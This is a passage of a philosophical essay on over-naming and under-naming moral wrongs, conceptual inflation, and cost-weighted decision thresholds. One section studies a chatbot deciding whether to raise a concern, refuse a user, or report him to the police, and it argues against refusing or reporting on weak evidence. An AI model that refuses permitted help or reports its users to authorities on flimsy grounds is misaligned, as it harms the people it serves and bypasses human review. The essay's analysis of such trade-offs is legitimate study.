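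The idea of trumping up does little to help us identify false wrongs, because we can apply it only if we already know that the complaint has no basis. The women who spoke in Ithaca in 1975 also objected to conduct that many others found innocent. Motives do not settle the matter either, because a vain person can be right. According to *Moral grandstanding and the norms of moral discourse*, people generally cannot recognise grandstanding reliably, and should attend to the reasons that others give. Vaccarezza and Zuolo add that people can use the charge of moralism to deflect accurate accusations. A politician who calls his critics moralistic may be right that they have named a false wrong, or he may be trying to get a real one dismissed.

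### Inflated concepts

Some critics of over-naming worry less about particular accusations than about the effect on the concepts. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, examines their arguments. She defines conceptual inflation as a change in how people use a term that makes it easier to indicate a problem of a certain kind. People apply the term to more cases, and others accept this as appropriate. This happens across the political spectrum, with terms such as "censorship" and "cancelling" as well as "sexual harassment".

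One of her main examples is "racism". She cites the sociologists Miles and Brown, who observe that after the Second World War the word mainly referred to a belief that some races are naturally superior to others. People later applied it much more widely, including to any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, whether or not anyone intends it.

Critics say that such changes make communication harder. Suppose an employee complains that her company is racist, meaning that her colleagues are openly hostile to people of other races. Her manager may think she means indirect discrimination of a kind found in most companies. Defenders of such changes say that some have made communication easier. Before "sexual harassment" covered conduct in the street, they say, people harassed there found it harder to explain what had happened to them.

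Kitsik rejects both arguments because speakers can add detail. The employee can say that her colleagues insult people, and a woman harassed on a bus can describe the advances as unwanted and demeaning. Kitsik draws on Liao and Hansen, who point out that English has many ways to specify how racist something is and in what respect. Speakers can also invent a short name if one is missing.

This seems right about a whole community over time, but less so about one person at a particular moment. Farley and her colleagues invented a name for what had happened to Wood, but only after Wood had spoken to the benefits official. Extra detail also helps only if the listener takes it in. A harm classifier that learns from yes-or-no labels receives the word "harassment" without any qualifications the labeller might have wanted to add. So Kitsik probably underestimates the harm to communication where officials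 or programs use only categories, though this can count against narrow concepts as well as broad ones.

Critics also say that a broad concept hides differences. The philosopher Ishani Maitra worries that "sexual harassment" covers both a boss who demands sex in exchange for a promotion and a workplace with a hostile atmosphere, which may be different wrongs that call for different responses. Supporters reply that a broad concept brings out similarities, such as how harassment at work and harassment in the street both make it harder for women to take part in public life.

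Kitsik thinks both sides exaggerate the power of words. Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes, but they can still tell them apart. Similarly, someone who calls both a hiring system and a racial insult racist can still see that only the insult requires a hostile person, and someone who reserves the word for the insult can still see that both keep people out of jobs.

She does find a real effect on collective attention, by which she means how a community divides its money, time and effort among problems. Words such as "racism" and "sexual harassment" can move people to act by arousing emotion. In one line of experiments, people took longer to name the ink colour of threatening words such as "crash" than of neutral ones such as "clock", apparently because the meaning distracted them. Arousing emotion is an unreliable way to move people, though, because a word that disgusts them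 may make them look away, and people who hear "racism" as an accusation may just defend themselves.

Institutional commitments do not depend on anyone's feelings. If a university has promised to deal with sexual harassment, its rector has to act on a complaint made under that name even if he has no emotional reaction to the word. Similarly, once psychologists classed compulsive gambling as an addiction, researchers committed to studying addiction had a reason to study gambling. A broad concept of racism also encourages researchers to examine practices such as hiring by word of mouth, which can exclude people unintentionally.

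Attention is limited, so a problem that gains attention usually takes it from another. Whether that is harmful depends on which problem deserves it more. Kitsik suggests that the answer changes as a community achieves its goals, so that once it has largely eliminated the worst harassment at work, it may be right to turn to subtler kinds. But if a broadened concept includes conduct that is not a problem at all, any attention that conduct receives is wasted. This gives the critics a sound argument against over-naming, but not against broad concepts in general. The argument rests on mechanisms that Kitsik calls plausible. The experiments she cites used words like "crash", and she does not measure how much money or time any broader concept has redirected.

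Critics of inflation often cite Nick Haslam, but he does not take their side. He told McBain (2022), in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*, that he had not meant his 2016 paper on concept creep to criticize people who use "trauma" broadly. The political right took it up anyway, as evidence that the left had become oversensitive. In the paper, Haslam places a balanced view somewhere between "conservative reaction" and "liberal celebration".

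He told McBain that a sensitive concept of harm helps people recognise suffering and misconduct they used to tolerate, and he connects broader concepts with laws against emotional abuse and coercive control. His later research suggests that people with broad concepts of harm tend to be more empathetic and more sensitive to injustice, including injustice that does not affect them. But he also thinks broad concepts may make people less resilient and encourage them to define themselves by what they have suffered. Calling more behaviour abusive may deepen political divisions, and calling an insult violence may make a punch seem less serious. Most of these problems could arise even if every newly included case were a real harm, so they are not specific to over-naming.

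### Whom restraint protects

The main objection to all these arguments is that restraint in naming wrongs protects people who benefit from the current list. The professor lost nothing when the benefits office refused to recognise what he had done to Wood. If accusers must always prove their case, and this is hardest for people with little influence over shared concepts, the burden of proof will tend to favour those who already have power.

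Buchanan and Powell's work suggests that powerful people also benefit from false wrongs. In their view, a rule can survive because it serves an elite, even if it harms most of the society. The rules of the Indian caste system, for instance, may have helped the descendants of conquerors keep power by reserving valued positions for them and discouraging them from marrying the descendants of the conquered. People once widely regarded it as immoral to resist the government or to refuse to die for king and country, beliefs that plainly served kings. Someone who wants to weaken the powerful therefore has reason to worry about over-naming as well as under-naming.

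But people can give this answer only if they apply the burden of proof to old wrongs as well as new ones. Someone who demands strong evidence that leering is harassment, but none that premarital sex is immoral, is defending the existing list of wrongs. Even a consistent sceptic will protect some wrongdoers for a while, since it takes time to make the case against conduct that nobody has yet named.

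How long this takes depends on how much proof the sceptic demands. Buchanan and Powell think we can sometimes reject an old prohibition without waiting to see what happens, if it causes terrible suffering, its benefits go arbitrarily to one group, and it clearly lacks any justification. A similar test could apply to new wrongs. Carmita Wood became ill and lost her job because the professor harassed her. Only the professor benefited, and nobody could have offered a good reason for allowing the harassment. A cautious judge who knew those facts could have condemned it in 1974, before it had a name.

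## The case for letting costs set the threshold

In Carmita Wood's case, the miss did more harm than a false alarm would have done, but in a criminal trial a false alarm may do more harm. Someone who compares such cases may decide that neither error is worse in general. On this view, whoever judges a case should estimate how much harm each error would do in that case, and use those estimates to decide how much evidence to require.

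### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a judge thinks that an act has probability p of being a real wrong. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct verdicts cost nothing. If she says "wrong", she will be mistaken with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If she does not, the expected cost is p × M. Saying "wrong" is therefore the cheaper choice when

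p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. If the costs are equal, it is 0.5. On a literal reading of Blackstone's ratio, a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the judge does not have to put a dollar value on either error.

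*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of this formula for computer programs that sort things into two classes. Elkan points out that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. A bank may refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer. Similarly, a judge with a threshold of 0.1 will say "wrong" about many acts that she believes are probably innocent. That seems dishonest if she is making an accusation, but not if she is only asking someone to take a second look.

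Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An official who counts sparing Wood hardship as a benefit of a correct verdict, and also counts that hardship as a cost of a miss, has counted it twice and will set the threshold too low.

### Base rates and payoffs

The formula takes the probability as given. Signal detection theory adds an account of how a judge should reach it, starting from the base rate, b, which is the share of cases examined that really are wrongs. She then considers the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable her evidence would be if the act were a wrong than if it were not. Landy shows that she should say "wrong" when this ratio exceeds a value called β (beta):

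β = ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (F ÷ M)

In the standard bell-curve model, this is the same as placing the threshold on the strength of the evidence at

c = d′ ÷ 2 + (ln β) ÷ d′

where c is the number of standard deviations above the average for non-wrongs. When β is 1 its logarithm is zero, and the threshold lies midway between the two averages. Rarer wrongs and costlier false alarms both push it up.

Consider a judge with a d′ of 2 for whom a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

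| Base rate | Best threshold (c) | Real wrongs caught | Innocent acts condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.10 | 98% | 54% |
| 10% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | 1.85 | 56% | 3% |

In every row she says "wrong" when the probability passes 0.1. But when wrongs are rare, it takes much stronger evidence to raise the probability that far.

Base rates and payoffs can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. Hardly any suitcases contain bombs, which is a reason for airport screeners to demand strong evidence, but missing a bomb would be a disaster, which is a reason to act on weak evidence. Landy reports that when signals become rare or the payoffs lopsided, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. A person who learned to judge where wrongs were common would therefore tend to over-name them where they are rare.

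Programs can make a similar mistake. Suppose half the examples used to train a classifier are wrongs, and the classifier gives a new message a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one. If only 2% of messages in ordinary use are wrongs, the odds before any evidence are one to 49 instead of even. The correct odds are then nine to 49, a probability of about 0.16. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, but it works only if operators know the new base rate and nothing else about the messages has changed.

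The scores must also be accurate, so that about 30% of the acts scored at 0.3 really are wrongs. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested programs on six datasets covering content moderation, safety and search. In the moderation and safety tests, they set a limit on the share of harmful items among those a program let through, and used that limit as the threshold. Accurate scores would have kept the harm within the limit. Across all six datasets, this method exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings they could measure. When they instead chose thresholds with a statistical test on labelled examples, the limit was exceeded in only 7.8% of settings. Before operators set the threshold at F ÷ (F + M), they therefore need to check the scores against labelled examples, which requires a reference standard.

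### Twenty wrongs in a thousand cases

Suppose a judge examines 1,000 cases, of which 20 are real wrongs. She catches 90% of the wrongs and falsely flags 10% of the other 980 cases, which gives 18 hits, 2 misses and 98 false alarms. A judge who flagged nothing would have 20 misses and no false alarms. The first judge has 18 fewer misses but 98 more false alarms, so she does better only if a miss is more than 98 ÷ 18, or about 5.4, times as bad as a false alarm.

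The threshold formula gives the same answer. Of the 116 cases she flags, 18 are real wrongs, so the probability that a flagged case is a real wrong is about 0.16. The formula gives a threshold of 0.16 when a miss is about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

If she falsely flagged only 2% of the innocent cases while still catching 90% of the wrongs, she would average 19.6 false alarms, and the break-even figure would fall to about 1.1. She cannot achieve both rates just by moving her threshold. The next table compares her options when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Its third row uses the bell-curve model.

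| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never says "wrong" | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Catches 90%, falsely flags 10% | 2 | 98 | 116 |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 5.4 | 25.5 | 74 |
| Catches 90%, falsely flags 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 38 |

Here, better sensitivity helps more than even the best change of threshold, but this is not always so. If the two errors cost the same, moving the threshold would cut her total cost from 100 to about 14, while the more sensitive judge in the last row would have a total of about 22 unless she also moved her threshold.

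A judge can often improve her sensitivity by gathering more evidence before she decides. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) work out when doctors should do this. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without further testing if it is above a higher one, and order a test if it is in between. The more reliable and less risky the test, the wider that middle range. A moral judge's test might be a single question. Cornell's personnel director could, with almost no effort, have asked Kate Harps what happened at work when she turned down lunch with her boss.

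### Separate thresholds for separate acts

Calling something wrong can lead to very different actions, and the cost of a mistake depends on the action. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him track his partner's phone and says she has agreed. The chatbot estimates a 0.3 probability that he is using the phone to control her. It could raise a concern, refuse to help, or report him. The cost ratios below are illustrative, and each row sets the smaller cost to 1.

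| Act | Cost ratio | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 0.3 | Expected cost of not acting at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | A miss costs 9 times a false alarm | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Refuse to help | Both cost the same | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Report him | A false alarm costs 19 times a miss | 0.95 | 13.3 | 0.3 |

With these costs, the chatbot should raise a concern but not refuse or report. An innocent man loses a few seconds if the chatbot asks him an unnecessary question about consent, but he may face the police if it reports him. If the developers used a single threshold for "wrong" to trigger all three acts, it would be unsuitable for at least two of them. At 0.1 the chatbot would report people on flimsy evidence, and at 0.95 it would hardly ever ask a question.

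Even a correct report can do harm. If the man really is controlling his partner, he might punish her for it. Elkan's general formula accounts for this by replacing M with the harm from a miss minus the harm from a hit. If reporting him would leave her no better off than silence, that difference is zero or negative, and the chatbot should not report him however sure it is.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science developed much of this reasoning while arguing about whether science can be free of values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it cannot. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is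 sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had been that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked how sure they needed to be. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Richard Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, either the doctor or the vet gets the wrong advice. Jeffrey thought scientists should instead report a probability and let others decide what to do. By the same reasoning, a moral value learner should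 report a probability such as 0.3 instead of "wrong" or "not wrong", so that whoever uses the number can apply a threshold suited to the act.

Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he conceded that the objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his position.

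Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the more practical reply that scientists make risky choices long before they have a number to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third, the seven experts could not agree and took majority votes. Treating every borderline slide as harmless makes dioxins look safer and puts the public at risk, while treating them all as cancerous may burden industry with needless regulation. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

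People who label examples for a harm classifier are in much the same position as the pathologists. A labeller who marks every doubtful message as harmless, out of fairness to the senders, has already decided that false alarms are worse than missed harms. The classifier is trained on her labels as if they were facts, so it gives lower scores than it otherwise would. An operator with the same concern for senders may then raise the threshold, unaware that the labeller has already allowed for false alarms. Jeffrey's division of labour works only if labellers report their doubts instead of resolving them.

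A mistaken finding can also do harm when no particular decision depends on it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes by computer. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may adopt less effective policies, while the opposite error may lead governments to waste money on programs that cannot achieve their aims.

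### When the costs are uncertain

People are often unsure how the two errors compare. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine that a student tells you, her professor, that another student has sexually assaulted her. One norm tells you to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Another tells you to believe people who report such assaults, because institutions have so often ignored them. Many people find both norms compelling, but few could say that one is exactly eleven times as important as the other.

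Babic and Johnson King argue that suspending judgement is not neutral, because it already denies your student the trust she was asking for. Treating the two errors as equally bad is not neutral either, since that is as precise a moral claim as any other.

Their own proposal belongs to a family of views called moral encroachment, on which moral considerations can affect what a person ought to believe, as well as what she ought to do. Suppose that 70 of the 100 students accused in your state last year were disciplined, and assume for now that all 70 were guilty and the other 30 innocent. If you think false accusations are considerably worse than disbelieving victims, you start with a cautious belief, which counts for as much as having already seen 10 guilty students and 20 innocent ones. Adding the new cases gives

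(10 + 70) ÷ (10 + 20 + 100) = 80 ÷ 130

or just over 0.61, instead of the 0.7 that the record alone would suggest. If you are modestly unsure about the numbers 10 and 20, the starting belief has less influence and the estimate rises to 0.64. If you are very unsure, it rises to 0.68.

The less willing you are to commit to a view about the costs, the closer your belief comes to that of someone who considers the two errors equally bad. Babic and Johnson King call the extreme case "moral spinelessness", and think you can avoid it by ruling out absurd cost ratios, such as a billion to one. Your starting belief also regains influence if you distrust the record. In their example, allowing for mistakes in the disciplinary verdicts lowers the estimate to 0.55.

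They are right that refusing to choose a ratio is not neutral. But letting the costs alter the probability is risky if they also set the threshold. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 0.67. The record's 0.7 would pass, but the 0.61 already lowered by worry about false accusations would not, because that worry would have counted twice. Babic and Johnson King could reply that every starting belief reflects some weighting of the errors, so the costs cannot be kept out of the probability. Even so, a professor who has already allowed for the costs in the probability should not allow for them again in the threshold. Jeffrey's argument suggests that the threshold is the better place for them, since a counsellor and a disciplinary panel may both need the estimate but would face different costs.

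Uncertainty about the ratio causes problems even when the costs affect only the threshold. Suppose you think a miss is equally likely to be three or nine times as bad as a false alarm. If you fix the cost of a false alarm at 1, the average cost of a miss is 6 and the threshold is about 0.14. If you fix the cost of a miss at 1, the average cost of a false alarm is about 0.22 and the threshold is about 0.18. The formula doesn't determine which cost to hold fixed, so an act with a probability of 0.16 is above the threshold under the first choice and below it under the second.

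### Who sets the prices

Anyone who estimates the harm of a miss already has some idea of how bad the wrong is. If the New York official had used the threshold formula in 1974, he would presumably have estimated that harm as a few lost payments for a woman who had quit for personal reasons. He would have rejected Wood's claim and believed he had weighed the harms properly.

He could have avoided part of this mistake without the concept of sexual harassment by counting Wood's chronic pain and lost income. But those harms do not show that anyone wronged her, and they leave out the humiliation of being treated that way by her boss. To judge how bad that humiliation was, he would have needed much of the moral understanding he lacked.

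A related problem arises when a concept's definition includes the harm. *The threshold model revisited* describes this problem in medicine, where some diseases are defined by the outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent. The usual formula then counts those outcomes twice, once in the probability that the patient has the disease and again in the cost of leaving it untreated. Managers could make the same mistake if their workplace counts conduct as harassment only when it causes serious distress. The medical remedy is to set a threshold for the probability of the outcome, which in the workplace example would be the distress.

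Rudner would have accepted that the costs assigned to errors contain moral judgements. He thought such judgements were unavoidable and that objectivity meant being precise about which ones a scientist was making. The formula helps by making them explicit. If an official writes down that a miss is half as bad as a false alarm, Wood's supporters have a definite claim to dispute, which they lack if the official merely finds Wood's reasons "non-compelling". But somebody still has to dispute it, because the formula produces a threshold whether or not the costs entered are right.

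### Wrongs that may not be tradable

A man whom a program falsely reports to the police might say that nobody was entitled to risk his liberty for other people's safety, however favourable the ratio. This is close to Findley's claim that the burden of proof was never based on comparing harms. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) derives decision thresholds from the values of the four possible outcomes. It accepts that possible violations of rights complicate weighing those values, but notes that many uses of such programs do not involve any.

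Giving a violation of rights an infinite cost does not solve the problem. If F is infinite, the threshold is 1, and since nobody is ever completely certain, nobody could report or punish anyone. If M is infinite as well, the formula is undefined. Babic and Johnson King describe a similar deadlock about belief. Some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong someone, for instance if you conclude from a wine stain that your spouse, a recovering alcoholic, has been drinking. You might then wrong the accused student by believing the accusation and wrong your own student by not believing it, which would leave you no permissible option if you must never wrong anyone.

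A more promising approach is to treat rights as limits on which acts are available. Douglas argues that ethics forbids experiments on people without their consent because of what the experiments do to them, not because the results might be mistaken. Values also help scientists decide which mistakes to risk, but only among the methods that ethics allows. Developers could similarly forbid a program from reporting anyone until a person has reviewed the case, whatever the probability, and decide the rest by weighing costs.

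The reviewer still needs a threshold, because any institution that reports people will sometimes report an innocent one. A threshold of 0.95 is equivalent to treating a false report as 19 times as harmful as a miss, even if whoever chose it was thinking only about what the accused is owed. If misses became twice as harmful, someone who sets thresholds by cost would lower this one to about 0.90, while someone who thinks the accused has a right to that standard of proof would keep it at 0.95. The second view has considerable appeal for reporting and punishing, but much less for raising a concern, since few people would claim a right never to be asked an awkward question.

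### Wrongs with no probability

The formula needs a probability, so it cannot help with a wrong for which the judge has no concept. Suppose a program had read Wood's claim in 1974 and put the chance that it involved any of the wrongs it had concepts for, such as assault or unpaid wages, at 2%. It would flag her claim only if its threshold were below 0.02, which makes sense only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold that low, it would also flag a great many ordinary grievances. And the 2% would not be the probability of sexual harassment, for which the program would have no number. Jeffrey mentions an influential school of statisticians who held that in many cases nobody can justify assigning any probability to a hypothesis, including zero or an equal probability for every hypothesis.

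The statistician Abraham Wald proposed deciding without such probabilities by choosing the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic for general use, since it amounts to assuming that conditions will be the worst possible for whatever policy we choose. Wald's method would not have helped Wood anyway, because it still requires a list of the possibilities and the loss from each mistake.

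Costs can justify looking for missing concepts, however. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is. Socrates answers in part that we will be better and braver if we believe we ought to try. Jeffrey reads this as a bet. If knowledge is worth 1,000 and a wasted search costs 1, it is rational to search even when the chance of success is about one in a thousand. He made up these numbers for amusement, and nobody knows the real ones. But Williams's argument from history suggests that the chance of finding some unrecognised wrong is not tiny. At the benefits office, a search might have meant rereading the claims that officials had rejected as "personal" and asking what they had in common.

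## The case that the two errors feed each other

The threshold formula weighs misses against false alarms, but one error can also cause the other. In Wendy Sanford's case, the lack of a concept led to a false alarm. Several philosophers describe ways the reverse can happen, where using the name of a wrong too freely makes people worse at noticing it. If they are right, someone who condemns more readily to avoid misses may make more of both errors.

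### Words that lose their old meaning

In the 1980s the sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for the work of managing your own feelings to produce feelings in someone else. Flight attendants, for example, have to be friendly to hostile passengers, and employers often tell such workers to feel friendly as well as act friendly. The work can cause stress and emotional numbness, and it often goes unrecognised and unpaid. Workers thanked Hochschild for naming what they did for so much of the day. Popular writers later used the phrase for housework, childcare and keeping up family relationships, and it now often means any thankless task that falls mainly to women.

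Morgan (2024), in *Hermeneutical disarmament*, argues that changes like this can open a new hermeneutical gap. He defines hermeneutical disarmament as the process by which a change in the meaning of a word or phrase leaves someone less able to understand or communicate what it could once express. This happens only when the speaker has no similarly effective term to use instead. Unlike Fricker's gaps, which exist because nobody has yet coined or spread the right word, these gaps open after someone has done so, so a victory over hermeneutical injustice is never entirely secure.

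He illustrates the damage with three imaginary people. Alice knows "emotional labour" only in its newer sense and cannot understand why her girlfriend, a waiter, is so often stressed after work. Bella serves customers but thinks of her friendliness as good manners, so she blames herself for finding it hard and never joins her colleagues in asking to be paid for it. Charlie once understood the concept well. At a new workplace he gives up the phrase because his colleagues insist it means something else, and he gradually stops seeing what he has in common with service workers elsewhere.

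Morgan has a similar worry about "gaslighting", which people increasingly use for any lying or misleading. Suppose a group of friends has often heard the word from people whose partners lied about where they were. A woman then tells them that her husband is gaslighting her, meaning that he moves things around the house and denies it. The friends may well agree that he is gaslighting her, but they will miss the abuse because they now take the word to mean lying.

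Not all of Morgan's examples begin with over-naming. Housework is often unrecognised work, so people who call it emotional labour may be giving a real injustice the wrong name. "Libertarian" once referred to anarchists who opposed private property as well as the state, until defenders of private property took the word over. One of them, Murray Rothbard, was pleased that his side had "captured a crucial word from the enemy". "Woke" was a Black American term for alertness to racist injustice and violence before it became an insult for progressives. Opponents took both words from their original users without anyone having to condemn something innocent. Of the cases here, over-naming most plausibly leads to misses in the case of "gaslighting".

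### Whether other words will do

One objection is that someone who loses a word can use another one or describe what she means. Kitsik gave a similar answer to critics of conceptual inflation. A barista can say that she is worn out from smiling at customers all day without using the phrase "emotional labour".

Morgan has four replies:

- Another term may not present the thing in the same way. "Woke" compared noticing racial injustice to waking up, which suggested a change in someone's whole outlook. "Alert to racial injustice" does not.
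- Replacements are scarce. Hochschild coined her term after extensive fieldwork and spread it through an influential book, and only some words are evocative enough to catch on.
- Descriptions take time. On social media, a libertarian socialist may lose his audience before he has explained how he can oppose both the state and capitalism.
- A person can describe only what she already understands. Alice will not look for another name for emotional labour in the original sense, because she does not know that there is anything to name.

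The first reply is weak for some harm concepts, such as "gaslighting", a name taken from the title of a play and no help to someone who doesn't know the plot. Lack of time matters more, especially when a busy official or a short form leaves room for only a few words. The last reply is the strongest, because Kitsik assumes the speaker already knows what she wants to say. Even so, Alice could learn the idea another way. Sociologists and philosophers still explain the older meaning of "gaslighting" to general audiences, and someone who looks the word up because her friends overuse it may discover the narrower concept for the first time. Wider use could therefore lead some people to the concept while making it harder for others to learn.

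### Concepts that get in the way

A good concept can also fail because of the other concepts around it. The philosopher Nicole Dular, whose work *'Just The Facts'* discusses, calls one version of this problem hermeneutical excess, in which people already have a concept that fits but adopt a surplus one that distorts their understanding of it.

One of her examples is "reverse racism". Dular understands racism as a system that disadvantages people of colour. In her view, the idea of reverse racism turns it into a personal prejudice that anyone might hold or face. On her account, a false alarm leads to misses, because people who accept this idea may see racism in a programme meant to correct a disadvantage and overlook it in an institution where nobody is hostile. Her other main example is "nonconsensual sex", a term that presents a violent crime as a kind of sex. She reports that college administrators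 have used it for sex with someone unconscious or barely conscious, which let them treat the act as a breach of the honour code, like cheating.

The phrase "nonconsensual sex" gives a real wrong too mild a name, so it is not over-naming. "Reverse racism" is over-naming, but only by Dular's definition of racism. Someone who thinks racism includes any racial prejudice will say that white people can be its targets, and may still see that a hiring system keeps Black people out of jobs. Dular cites opinion surveys in which many white Americans believe that white people face discrimination, and many deny that Black people face it in hiring. These surveys do not show that the phrase caused the denial, since both beliefs might come from the same political outlook.

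The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins has a clearer example, which *'Just The Facts'* also discusses. The "welfare queen" is a stereotype of a Black woman who is too lazy to work and lives extravagantly on public benefits. People who believe it blame poor Black women for a fault they do not have, which makes them less likely to notice the racism that keeps these women poor. The stereotype is hard to dislodge because part of it is true, since Black women in the United States do have disproportionately high rates of poverty. When politicians use it to justify cutting benefits, they help keep those rates high. Sanford's guilt had a similar effect on a smaller scale. As long as she and her husband thought her character was the problem, they had no reason to look for an illness or to ask whether she was too isolated.

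Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice: Distortion and Conceptual Aptness*, considers a case where everybody already had the right concept. Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford, sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. His father wrote to the judge about his sporting and academic achievements. A childhood friend wrote that he was not a monster, and that rape on campuses "isn't always because people are rapists". The judge sentenced him to six months in jail, of which he served three. Falbo argues that two distorted images worked together in his favour: the "golden boy" who can do no wrong, and the rapist as a creepy stranger or a monster. Turner's supporters knew what a rapist was but didn't recognise him as one, much as people who know what fruit is may not realise that an avocado is one.

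The monster fits the argument better than the golden boy, which isn't an example of over-naming either, because it flatters its subject. People who exaggerate how strange and savage rapists are will tend to miss the ones who seem ordinary. But Turner was convicted despite such images, so whatever influence they had was on his sentence and on what his supporters were willing to call him.

Some distortion is deliberate, or at least active. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Han Edgoose uses the term "hermeneutical sabotage" for cases where members of dominant groups distort concepts that marginalised people have developed, or introduce prejudiced new ones. Such sabotage combines the loss Morgan describes with the surplus Dular describes.

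### Wrongly left out and wrongly put in

Philosophers also speak of conceptual injustice, which someone suffers when others wrongfully exclude her from a concept or include her in it. A doctor might tell a woman with endometriosis that she is not ill. A parole board might rely on a biased algorithm to class a model prisoner as likely to reoffend. On this account, wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion are wrong for the same reason. Each frustrates a moral entitlement, in these cases the patient's to have her suffering taken seriously and the prisoner's to unbiased treatment.

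The injustices are of the same kind, but they can differ in how much harm they do. The patient may have to work through severe pain without sick leave, while the prisoner may lose years of freedom. The account separates the moral injury from these practical consequences. If a clerical error led to the prisoner's release anyway, the board would still have wronged him, but he would have lost no time. Someone who accepts the symmetry can therefore still demand much stronger evidence for keeping the prisoner in prison than for giving the patient a sick note.

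Symmetry also does not show that either error causes the other, although a single judgement can contain both. Falbo cites the philosopher Kate Manne's point that when it is his word against hers, believing him discredits her as lying or confused. A manager who decides that a true harassment complaint is malicious misses the harassment and also wrongly accuses the woman of lying. The New York benefits office made only the first error with Carmita Wood, since it did not accuse her of inventing anything.

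### Listeners who stop believing

Even when a word keeps its meaning, the people who use it can lose credibility. Gibbons, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, discusses how this can happen to people who try to improve a concept by widening it. Suppose a student says that a visiting speaker traumatised her. Most of her listeners have a narrower concept of trauma, so they think she is exaggerating. They may then doubt her the next time she uses the word, even in a sense they would normally accept.

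A listener does not have to be prejudiced or careless to react like this. Suppose a manager thinks that one in five of the incidents an employee might report really is harassment, and that she reports 80% of the real cases and 10% of the others. When she makes a complaint, he should give it a two-thirds chance of being right. If he comes to believe that she reports 40% of the others, the chance falls to one-third. A manager who acts only on complaints that are more likely right than wrong will then ignore all of hers, including those about real harassment.

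Misusing a word may harm other people who use it. "Disinformation" was supposed to mean false or misleading information spread on purpose. Gibbons notes that political actors can also use the word simply to discredit their opponents. The more they do so, the more cynical listeners become, and someone who uses the word carefully then struggles to be taken seriously.

On Gibbons's account, people can lose credibility as the boy who cried wolf did even if their earlier alarms were true, as long as listeners believe they were false. When the factory workers near Cornell made a joke of "sexual harassment", the phrase was too new to have been overused. Naming a real wrong that listeners do not yet recognise can therefore damage a speaker's credibility, so anyone who challenges other people's concepts runs this risk, whether or not the challenge is justified. Gibbons likewise says that he intends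 his argument neither to support nor to oppose any particular change.

### Finer concepts

If wide words cause some of these problems, one remedy is to use more specific ones. Gibbons distinguishes changing the meaning of an old word from adding a more specific term beside it. People who argue that speech can be violence give an old word a new meaning that competes with the established one, so some listeners misunderstand them and others accuse them of abusing the language. The term "sexual harassment" named a particular kind of harassment without changing the meaning of "harassment". Gibbons thinks any such change can backfire, but that changing an old word's meaning is the most likely to, and he recommends alternatives where possible.

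Morgan gives similar advice. He accepts that the wider use of "emotional labour" did some good, because it gave people who do unrecognised work at home a name for it. But it also made the term less useful to service workers. A new term for the work at home would have done the same good without that harm.

Splitting a category can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a personnel office receives 100 complaints about supervisors. In 20 of them, the supervisor humiliated one employee week after week. In another 20, the supervisor began finding small faults with a woman after she stopped going out with him, as Kate Harps's boss did. The other 60 are not harassment. Thirty concern supervisors who shout at anyone who breaks a safety rule, and 30 concern supervisors who find small faults with everybody.

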